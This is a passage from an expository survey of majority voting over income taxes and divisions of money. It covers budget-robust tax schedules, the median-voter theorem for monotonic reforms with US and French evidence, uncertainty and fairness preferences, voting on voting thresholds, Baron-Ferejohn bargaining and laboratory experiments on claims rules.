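Berliant and Boyer mention an objection to this approach. Voters at the two ends of the income scale might prefer another schedule to the median candidate's. The only justification for excluding that schedule from the contest is the assumption that politicians cannot keep promises, but a party that expects to stand in the next election has a reason to keep them.

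### A tax that suffices for any population

Berliant and Gouveia use the government's budget requirement to narrow the set of possible taxes that people vote on. In their model, the government chooses the tax before it knows how many people of each ability the country has, and the tax must raise enough money whatever those numbers turn out to be.

A simple case with fixed incomes shows how this helps. Suppose there are 100 people who each earn 10, 20 or 30, but nobody knows in advance how many earn each amount. Richer populations need more public spending, though not in proportion. If the mean income turns out to be m, the government needs m/2 − m²/200 per person, which is 4.5 for a mean of 10, 8 for a mean of 20 and 10.5 for a mean of 30. Each of these taxes raises enough for every possible population:

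| Tax | Person earning 10 pays | Person earning 20 pays | Person earning 30 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 plus 40% of income | 4.5 | 8.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 plus 30% of income | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 4.5 plus 20% of income | 6.5 | 8.5 | 10.5 |

People who earn 20 like the second tax best. No tax can charge them less than 8, because everybody might earn 20, and the tax must then raise 8 per person. To outvote them, the poorest and the richest would need a tax that charges people earning 10 less than 5 and people earning 30 less than 11. But if half of the population earned 10 and the other half 30, the mean would again be 20, and this tax would raise less than the necessary 8 per person. Any rival to the second tax can therefore benefit only the poorest or only the richest, so the second tax is a majority winner unless one of these groups is more than half of the population.

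Berliant and Gouveia (2024), in *On the Political Economy of Nonlinear Income Taxation*, derive the spending requirement from how much of a public service is worth providing. The lowest taxes that always meet this requirement cross each other only once, as in the table. The paper shows that they still cross only once when people choose how much to work, so the median voter's favourite among these taxes wins.

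They stress that even a little uncertainty about the population is enough for the result, and that certainty is the exceptional case. But the result also needs a strict budget rule. The government has to raise enough revenue even from a population as unlikely as one in which everybody earns 10, and it collects more than it needs from most others. A government that can borrow when revenue falls short, or change the tax the following year, does not have to exclude the schedules that cause cycles.

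### Votes on reforms

Parliaments usually vote on changes to an existing income tax. In *Politically Feasible Reforms of Non-Linear Tax Systems*, Bierbrauer, Boyer and Peichl (2020) study which changes a majority would support. They call a reform monotonic if the change in people's tax bills only rises or only falls as income rises, as with a tax cut or a tax increase that is larger for richer people. Any money that a reform raises or loses changes everyone's grant by the same amount.

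Their main theorem is that a majority gains from a monotonic reform if and only if the median earner does. Suppose a reform cuts taxes by 5 per cent of income, which is 0.5 for Ana, 1 for Ben and 3 for Cleo. If nobody works more, the grant falls by 1.5, so Ana and Ben lose and the reform fails. If people work enough extra that the grant falls by only 0.9, Ben gains 0.1, Cleo gains 2.1 and the reform passes. Everyone richer than Ben gets a larger tax cut and loses the same amount of grant, so they gain whenever he does.

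Since the median earner gains from every monotonic reform that passes, a series of such reforms can never return to its starting point. In the cycle over Ben's favourite schedule, two of the three steps are monotonic and Ben gains from both. The first step is not monotonic, because it cuts taxes for Ana and Cleo and raises them for Ben. The theorem therefore rules out cycles only if nobody proposes a change that helps low and high earners at the expense of middle earners, and it does not show that any schedule is unbeatable.

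The theorem also predicts the direction of change. Suppose the existing tax is efficient, meaning that no reform could help some people without hurting others. Cutting the rate on a band of income below the median then wins a majority, because everyone above the band saves the full amount of the cut and loses less than that in grant. Raising the rate on a band above the median also wins, because only people richer than the median earner pay it. A long series of reforms should therefore produce low rates on small incomes, high rates on large ones and a steep rise in between. This is close to the schedule that Brett and Weymark's median candidate would propose.

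Bierbrauer and colleagues find part of this pattern in the United States. The Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the wages of low-income working families, made marginal rates at the bottom negative. By 2019 it paid about 63 billion dollars to 25 million recipients, according to Berliant and Boyer. But top rates fell sharply over the same decades, although under this pattern they should have stayed the same or risen. Bierbrauer and colleagues suggest that top rates fell because people believed that responses to taxation were strong. With an elasticity of about 1, which leading economists defended in the 1990s, higher taxes on the rich would have hurt everybody.

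### Does tax policy follow the median earner?

Meltzer and Richard's model predicts more redistribution where the gap between mean and median income is larger. They tested this in 1983 and found support for it. *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?* repeats the test with data on the American states from 1979 to 1991 and finds little evidence for the model. It measures redistribution by the share of income that states devote to it. Berliant and Boyer also describe the model's explanatory power as limited.

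Tests of the theorem on reforms start by checking how many reforms are monotonic. Bierbrauer and colleagues examined 394 changes to the official tax schedules of 33 mostly rich countries between 2000 and 2016 and found that 78 per cent were monotonic. Boyer and colleagues found that 54 of 62 reforms in France between 1945 and 2016 were. In most of the other eight, only one tax bracket kept the reform from being monotonic.

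Bierbrauer and colleagues then simulated the effects of 11 major American reforms between 1964 and 2017, using between 90,000 and 200,000 tax returns a year. For each taxpayer, they compared the change in the tax bill with the change in revenue per person, under elasticities of 0, 0.25, 1 and 1.5. They counted a reform as consistent with the theorem if most people near the median and most people overall both gained or both lost. All 11 reforms were consistent with it at every elasticity.

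This agreement is weaker evidence for the median voter than it seems, because both groups' gains come from the same simulation. It shows mainly that the reforms were close enough to monotonic, not that the median earner got the reforms they wanted. If people do not respond to taxes at all, the tax cuts of 1964, 1981, 1986, 2001, 2003 and 2017 made the median earner and a majority of people worse off, once their share of the lost revenue is counted. At the elasticities that most economists now consider plausible, the cuts still seem to have hurt most people. They come close to paying for themselves only at high elasticities. The tax increases for top earners in 1990, 1993 and 2012 benefited the median earner at low elasticities but not at high ones.

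The choice of median earner also does not explain the result. The data leave out poor people who file no tax return, and including them moves the median down to the 44th percentile of the 2016 returns. Richer people are more likely to vote, and correcting for that alone moves the median up to the 57th percentile. Making both corrections brings it back to the middle.

The French test covers six major reforms between 2002 and 2019 and uses the same method, with survey data on 61,000 to 99,000 adults a year. Boyer and colleagues again find that most people near the median and most people overall were on the same side at every elasticity, and they conclude that French politics has closely followed the majority's preferences. But in their own figures, the tax cuts under President Chirac for incomes earned in 2003 and 2006 left at least the poorest six tenths of the population worse off at elasticities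 of 0 and 0.25. A majority gained from the later increases for top earners under Presidents Sarkozy and Hollande if the elasticity was low, though that majority was sometimes narrow. A majority also gained from President Macron's cut for 2019, which lowered the rate in the second bracket from 14 to 11 per cent.

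## When voters are uncertain, care about others or can bargain

People who vote on a tax reform rarely know exactly what they will earn while it is in force. They may also care about more than their own tax bill, or expect the people they outvote to propose something else next year. Each of these conditions can lead to a stable choice where self-interested voters with fixed incomes would have none, or to a compromise where such voters would choose an extreme.

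### Not knowing your future income

When incomes are certain, a majority vote on mixtures of two rules either selects one of the two rules or leaves every mixture unbeaten. Suppose instead that Vera has equal chances of earning 6 or 24 in a large country where the mean income is 10. Under a mixture that puts weight δ on laissez-faire and 1 − δ on full redistribution, she ends up with 10 − 4δ if she earns 6 and 10 + 14δ if she earns 24.

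Suppose also that her utility is logarithmic, so doubling her income is as good for her as halving it is bad. An equal chance of 6 or 24 is then worth the same to her as a certain 12, which is twice 6 and half of 24.

| Weight on laissez-faire | Vera gets, if she earns 6 | Vera gets, if she earns 24 | Certain amount worth the same to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 17 | 11.66 |
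| 0.89 | 6.44 | 22.46 | 12.03 |
| 1 | 6 | 24 | 12 |

At her best weight, the benefit of slightly more laissez-faire in the good case exactly offsets the harm in the bad case:

14/(10 + 14δ) = 4/(10 − 4δ).

The solution is δ = 100/112, or about 0.89. If Vera did not mind risk, she would choose δ = 1, because she expects to earn 15 and the mean is only 10. She gives up a little expected income for some insurance.

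Vera's preferences over the weight δ are single-peaked, as are those of anyone else who dislikes risk. In each possible future, the voter's amount follows a straight line as δ rises. For a voter who dislikes risk, each extra unit of money adds less utility than the last, so utility in each future is a concave curve in δ, one that never bends upwards. Expected utility is the probability-weighted average of these curves, so it is concave too. A concave curve cannot fall and then rise again, so Black's theorem applies to the vote.

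This allows a compromise to win. Suppose a third of voters are certain to earn 3, a third are certain to earn 12, and a third are in Vera's position, so that the mean is 10. The first group wants δ = 0 and the second wants δ = 1. Vera's group wants δ = 0.89, which is the median favourite and so beats every other weight by two votes to one. If the same people voted after learning their incomes, half would be below the mean and half above, so every mixture would be a majority winner.

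Vera values the compromise at only 0.03 more than laissez-faire. She would gain more from compromise if the mean were 12. Her best weight would then be exactly one half, and the resulting rule would be worth 12.73 to her, compared with 12 for either original rule. She would want pure laissez-faire if the mean were 9.6 or less, and full redistribution if it were 15 or more.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to an extreme. If people knew nothing about their prospects and thought themselves equally likely to end up in anybody's position, each would expect to earn the mean. As long as taxes did not reduce total income, putting any weight on laissez-faire would add risk without raising expected income, so everyone who disliked risk would vote for full redistribution. A compromise requires voters like Vera, whose prospects are better than average but risky.

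Uncertainty also does less to prevent cycles among mixtures of three rules, because their weights don't lie on a single line along which everyone's preferences could have one peak. If Ines, Jon and Kay were only slightly unsure of their incomes and needs, each would still rank the rules as before, and the cycle would remain.

### Doubts about an untried tax

Voters usually know what the current tax costs them better than what a proposed one would. Marhuenda and Ortuño-Ortín (1998), in *Income taxation, uncertainty and stability*, ask whether this alone can protect an existing tax from alternatives that would otherwise defeat it in a majority vote. In their model, incomes are certain and every tax has to raise the same revenue. Taxpayers who hear that a new tax would cost them 100 think they may pay more or less, for example 120 or 80 with equal chances. They dislike this risk, even though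 their expectations are right on average.

The two economists apply this to a flat tax without a grant, when rivals may have marginal rates that only rise or only fall with income. If the median income is below the mean and there is no uncertainty, some tax with rising rates always beats the flat tax. Under a rising-rate tax, the share of income paid in tax rises with income, so its supporters are the poorest part of the population. They are a majority only if they include the median earner. The strongest rival therefore charges the median earner least, with a low rate up to the median and the highest permitted rate above it.

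In one of their examples, the flat tax takes 40 per cent of income, the highest permitted rate is 80 per cent, and the richest half of the population earns 60 per cent of all income. The most dangerous rival charges the median earner about 35 per cent. For the flat tax not to lose to it, the median earner must believe that the rival's bill could turn out at least 14 per cent higher than announced. Otherwise, even the worst case would be cheaper than the flat tax.

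Marhuenda and Ortuño-Ortín conclude that moderate uncertainty can make a flat tax stable in egalitarian societies like this one. But uncertainty of 14 per cent is enough only for people who care almost only about the worst case. A median earner with logarithmic utility, like Vera's, would still vote for the rival unless the bill could turn out about 70 per cent higher or lower than announced. If the richest half earned 85 per cent of all income, the rival would charge the median earner only about 18 per cent, and even double that bill would be lower than the current one.

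Real voters may protect the existing tax more than this, because their expectations may be too pessimistic rather than right on average. During the debate on the American tax reform of 1986, a senator cited a poll in which 75 per cent of respondents expected to pay more tax. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that 79 per cent of those whose taxes changed would pay less.

### Voting on the voting rule

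A group can also protect existing rules by requiring a larger majority to replace them, but then its members have to agree on how large. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) study votes on the size of that majority. In their model, members vote now on how much support they will need later to make a change rather than keep things as they are. Each member knows only how likely they are to favour the change. Everyone wants to be on the winning side, and all care equally about winning.

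If voters already knew whether they favoured the change, supporters would want a threshold they could meet and opponents one that would stop them, so voting on the threshold would merely repeat the vote on the change. Uncertainty gives people lasting preferences over thresholds. These preferences are single-peaked and single-crossing, and people who are more likely to favour change want lower thresholds.

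If all members of a group are equally likely to favour change, simple majority rule is everyone's favourite, even in a group so conservative that this likelihood is only 1 per cent. In the rare case where most members favour a change, each member is more likely than not to be among them, and so wants the change to pass.

Barbera and Jackson call a threshold self-stable if the group, voting under that threshold, would not replace it. Some groups have no self-stable threshold. In their example, the first three of five voters favour change with probability 1/2, the fourth with probability 3/8 and the fifth with probability 3/16. The first three prefer a threshold of two votes, the fourth prefers three and the fifth prefers four.

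| Votes needed for a change | Who would replace it, and with what |
|---|---|
| 1 | All five voters, with 2 |
| 2 | Voters 4 and 5, with 3 |
| 3 | Voters 1, 2 and 3, with 2 |
| 4 | Voters 1, 2, 3 and 4, with 3 |
| 5 | All five voters, with 4 |

The group would alternate between thresholds of two and three votes. The preferences are single-peaked, but Black's theorem does not rule out this cycle because it assumes that each change needs a majority. When the threshold is two votes, a minority of two voters can replace it.

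The solution is to set a separate, higher threshold for changing the voting rule. Barbera and Jackson prove that a group always has a self-stable arrangement if it decides ordinary matters by simple majority and changes that rule only by unanimity. A two-thirds requirement for changing the rule can be too low. If 11 of 16 members are almost certain to favour change and the other five are almost certain to oppose it, the 11 want a threshold below a simple majority and have enough votes to impose it.

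California had the opposite arrangement until 2000. School bonds needed two thirds of the votes, but a simple majority could change that requirement through a ballot proposition. In 2000, Proposition 39 passed with 53.4 per cent of the vote and lowered the requirement to 55 per cent.

These results fit decisions where everyone has the same amount at stake, whichever side wins. Stakes differ when, for example, clubs vote on television money. If the differences are unrelated to how likely people are to favour change, preferences over thresholds are still single-peaked but may no longer be single-crossing.

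### Voters who care about equality

Wittman shows that voters who care enough about equality settle on equal shares even if they may propose any division of a fixed sum. In his model, each voter's utility is their own amount minus γ times the average distance between people's amounts and the mean, where γ measures how much they dislike inequality. Voters with γ = 0 are selfish. (Voters also value a larger total, but this makes no difference here because the sum is fixed.)

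If Ana, Ben and Cleo have 30 each, Ana and Ben can propose 45 each for themselves and nothing for Cleo. The amounts are then 15, 15 and 30 away from the mean, or 20 on average. Ana and Ben each gain 15 in money and lose 20γ, so they prefer equal shares if γ is above 3/4. The threshold is the same for smaller changes. With 28 for Ana and 31 each for Ben and Cleo, for example, Ben and Cleo each gain 1 and the average distance is 4/3.

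With an odd number N of voters, the strongest challenge to equal shares is a proposal that takes money from just under half of the voters and divides it equally among the others. If each winner gains g, the average distance from the mean is g(N + 1)/N, so no majority wants to leave equal shares if γ is at least N/(N + 1). This threshold rises from 0.75 for three voters towards 1 for large groups. If γ is even slightly below the threshold, equal shares lose to some unequal division, every unequal division loses to another division, and majority preferences are as unstable as those of selfish voters.

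A weight of γ = 1 does not require much generosity from an individual. Wittman imagines that the richest 10 million of 60 million Italians each give 10,000 to a different person among the poorest 10 million. The transfers reduce the average distance from the mean by a third of 10,000, so a rich Italian would vote for them only if γ were above 3. To make the same gift alone, a rich person would need a γ above 30 million, because a single gift barely changes the average. Someone who never gives to charity may still vote for a tax on themselves and everyone like them.

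The more voters are selfish, the more the others must care. If S of the N voters are selfish, and S is less than half of N, the others need a γ of at least N/(N + 1 − 2S). This minimum is 1.5 when one of three voters is selfish. With 101 voters, it is 0.99 if nobody is selfish and 4.6 if 40 are. If selfish voters are a majority, no amount of concern among the others is enough.

The argument also depends on everyone having the same idea of fairness. Ana may think everyone should get 30, while Cleo, who earned 60 of the 90, may think it fairer to keep her 60. Voters who care deeply about different ideas of fairness can disagree just as selfish voters do.

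### Looking one step ahead

Ana would be unwise to join every new majority that offers her more, since the next one may leave her with nothing. *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule* (Rubinstein, 1980) studies voters who refuse to replace option a with a better option b if a majority could then replace b with something worse for them than a. An option is stable if no majority of such voters would replace it.

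In Condorcet's cycle, voters 2 and 3 prefer z to x. But y beats z, and y is voter 3's worst option. Voter 3 therefore refuses to give up x for z, so x is stable. By the same reasoning, y and z are also stable.

Rubinstein proves that any finite list of options has a stable one if voters are never indifferent. Take the option a that loses to the fewest others, and suppose b beats it. At least as many options beat b as beat a. Since b beats a but not itself, some option c must beat b but not a. If everyone in a majority for b preferred c to a, then c would beat a. So at least one of them prefers a to c and refuses to vote for b.

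For three people who share 90, this reasoning makes almost every division stable. Any division that gives Ana more can lose to one in which Ben and Cleo take everything she has, so if she has something now, she refuses every change. The same holds for Ben and Cleo. A change can therefore pass only if two people currently have nothing. If Cleo has all 90, Ana and Ben will take it from her, but 45 each for Ana and Ben is stable, and so is 88 for Cleo and 1 each for the others.

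Voters this cautious can keep an option even when all of them prefer another. If the three may waste money, a division that gives them 1 each and throws away the other 87 is stable. All three would gain from 30 each, but each fears what a majority might do next. Rubinstein gives his own example of this problem and calls it a weakness of the concept, since the outcome voters fear may follow even if they refuse the change.

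The voters also misjudge one another. Ana fears that Ben and Cleo would take her new share, but Cleo would also have a share to lose, and if she were as cautious as Ana, she would refuse to take part. Such caution makes more sense in Rubinstein's example of a parliament with two identical houses. The upper house can amend a proposal only after the lower house has passed it, so members of the lower house can avoid a bad amendment by voting no.

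### Bargaining by successive proposals

Real committees do not let members reopen every decision. In a model that David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989, a member chosen at random proposes a division of the money, which becomes final if a majority votes for it. If the proposal fails, a proposer is again chosen at random, and the money may be worth less because of the delay.

Suppose three people share 90 and delay costs nothing. If a proposal fails, all three are in the same position as before, so each can expect 30 on average. The proposer needs one more vote, so the proposer offers 30 to one of the others, keeps 60 and leaves the third person with nothing. If each round of delay shrinks the money by a fifth, each can expect only 24 after a failure, so the proposer offers 24 and keeps 66. Either division would lose to some other division in an open vote, but bargaining ends once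 a proposal wins a majority.

This solution assumes that people's offers and votes do not depend on what happened in earlier rounds. In larger groups, threats to punish people for past behaviour can support many other divisions. Baron and Kalai (1990), in *Dividing a Cake by Majority*, suggest preferring the solution without threats because it is the simplest. They measure simplicity by how complex an automaton must be to carry out each player's strategy.

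A different order of moves changes who benefits. In *Cake Division by Majority Decision* (Gersbach and Pachl, 2006), three people each make one proposal in turn, and the group then chooses among the three. If none gets a majority, a lottery decides. The first person offers everything to the second, who offers everything back to the first. The third is then indifferent between sharing with the first and sharing with the second.

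Suppose each proposal has the same chance in the lottery, and the third person offers x to the first. If the first refuses, everyone votes for a different proposal. The first then has a one-third chance of 90 and a one-third chance of x, or 30 + x/3 on average. Accepting is at least as good if x is 45 or more, so the two split the money equally. As in Baron and Ferejohn's model, somebody gets nothing, but here the proposer doesn't get more than their partner.

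### Majority division in the laboratory

Economists have tested Baron and Ferejohn's model many times by having groups of people divide real money. Baranski and Morton (2021), in *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, analyse the data from all such experiments up to 2018. The most common agreement pays only enough people to form a majority. Proposers demand more for themselves than they offer others, and most groups agree without delay. Experience and communication bring the results closer to the theory.

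So these groups usually exclude a minority instead of sharing equally among everyone. Cycles cannot develop, because bargaining ends as soon as a majority agrees. The main departure from the theory is that after a proposal fails, people retaliate against the person who made it and those who supported it. Proposers who expect this have a reason to demand less.

In some experiments, a committee divides a new sum in every round, and the last division stays in force unless a majority replaces it. Cycles could occur in this setting, but the division in force tends to persist, even though participants vote selfishly and without much foresight. This persistence matches Rubinstein's prediction that groups keep what they have, but not his explanation.

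### Choosing a claims rule in the laboratory

People with unequal claims on a sum may see something other than equal shares as fair. In *On the Adjudication of Conflicting Claims*, Herrero, Moreno-Ternero and Ponti (2009) tested which rule such groups choose. They recruited 300 students at the University of Alicante, in 25 sessions of 12. Each group of three had claims of 49, 46 and 5 pesetas on an estate of 20. The students could choose among three rules, including the two ends of the TAL-family, equal awards (t = 1) and equal losses (t = 0).

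| Claim | Equal awards | Proportional | Equal losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 11.5 |
| 46 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

In the part of the experiment that resembled a majority vote, the three students chose a rule at the same time. If at least two chose the same rule, they received the amounts it gave them. Anyone who chose differently received nothing and paid a fine of 1 peseta, as did all three if they chose three different rules. They played 20 rounds with changing partners but kept their claims. Once everyone had settled on a rule, a student who switched alone would receive nothing and pay the fine, so any of the three rules could last.

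The students settled on the proportional rule. When the experimenters described the problem as the bankruptcy of a bank, all three students chose this rule in 55 per cent of the first ten rounds and 89 per cent of the last ten. When the students saw only tables of payments, the figures were 28 and 66 per cent. All three chose one of the other rules in at most 4 per cent of rounds. The student with the smallest claim gave up the most, receiving 1 peseta instead of the 5 that equal awards would have paid.

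Two explanations fit this result. The first is that the students may have chosen the proportional rule as a compromise. Each student has a different favourite, and the proportional rule is the middle student's favourite and everyone else's second choice, so it would also win pairwise majority votes. One student described it as "neither our best nor our worst option". The second is that the students may have thought it the fairest rule. The first explanation cannot account for the effect of the bankruptcy story, since the payments were the same with and without it.

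The experiment cannot fully separate the two explanations, because Herrero and colleagues used only one set of claims. Claims of 2, 4 and 12 on an estate of 9 would provide a better test. Equal awards would give the middle student 3.5 and the proportional rule would give 2, so equal awards would win a majority vote among self-interested students. If students still chose the proportional rule, their ideas of fairness would be the more likely reason.

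Herrero and colleagues also asked 164 other students to act as impartial arbitrators of the same problem in six settings. The proportional rule was the most popular choice in all six, but its share ranged from 89 per cent for depositors of a failed bank to 46 per cent for charities that the bank had promised to support. For three sons whose father had promised them more than he left, 38 per cent chose equal awards. For taxes, 33 per cent chose equal losses, which is the levelling tax. Ideas of fairness depend on the setting, which makes it less likely that voters will share one ideal as they do in Wittman's model.

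The procedure mattered even more than the setting. The students also played three games in which one student could force their favourite rule on the group, and the group ended up with that rule in 96 to 98 per cent of rounds. In the first game, this was the student with the smallest claim, who got equal awards.

*Fairness in bankruptcy situations* (2015) reports an experiment by Gächter and Riedl in which people who bargained freely over claims reached agreements closest to equal awards. With only two claimants, neither could be outvoted, and the one with the smaller claim could hold out for more.
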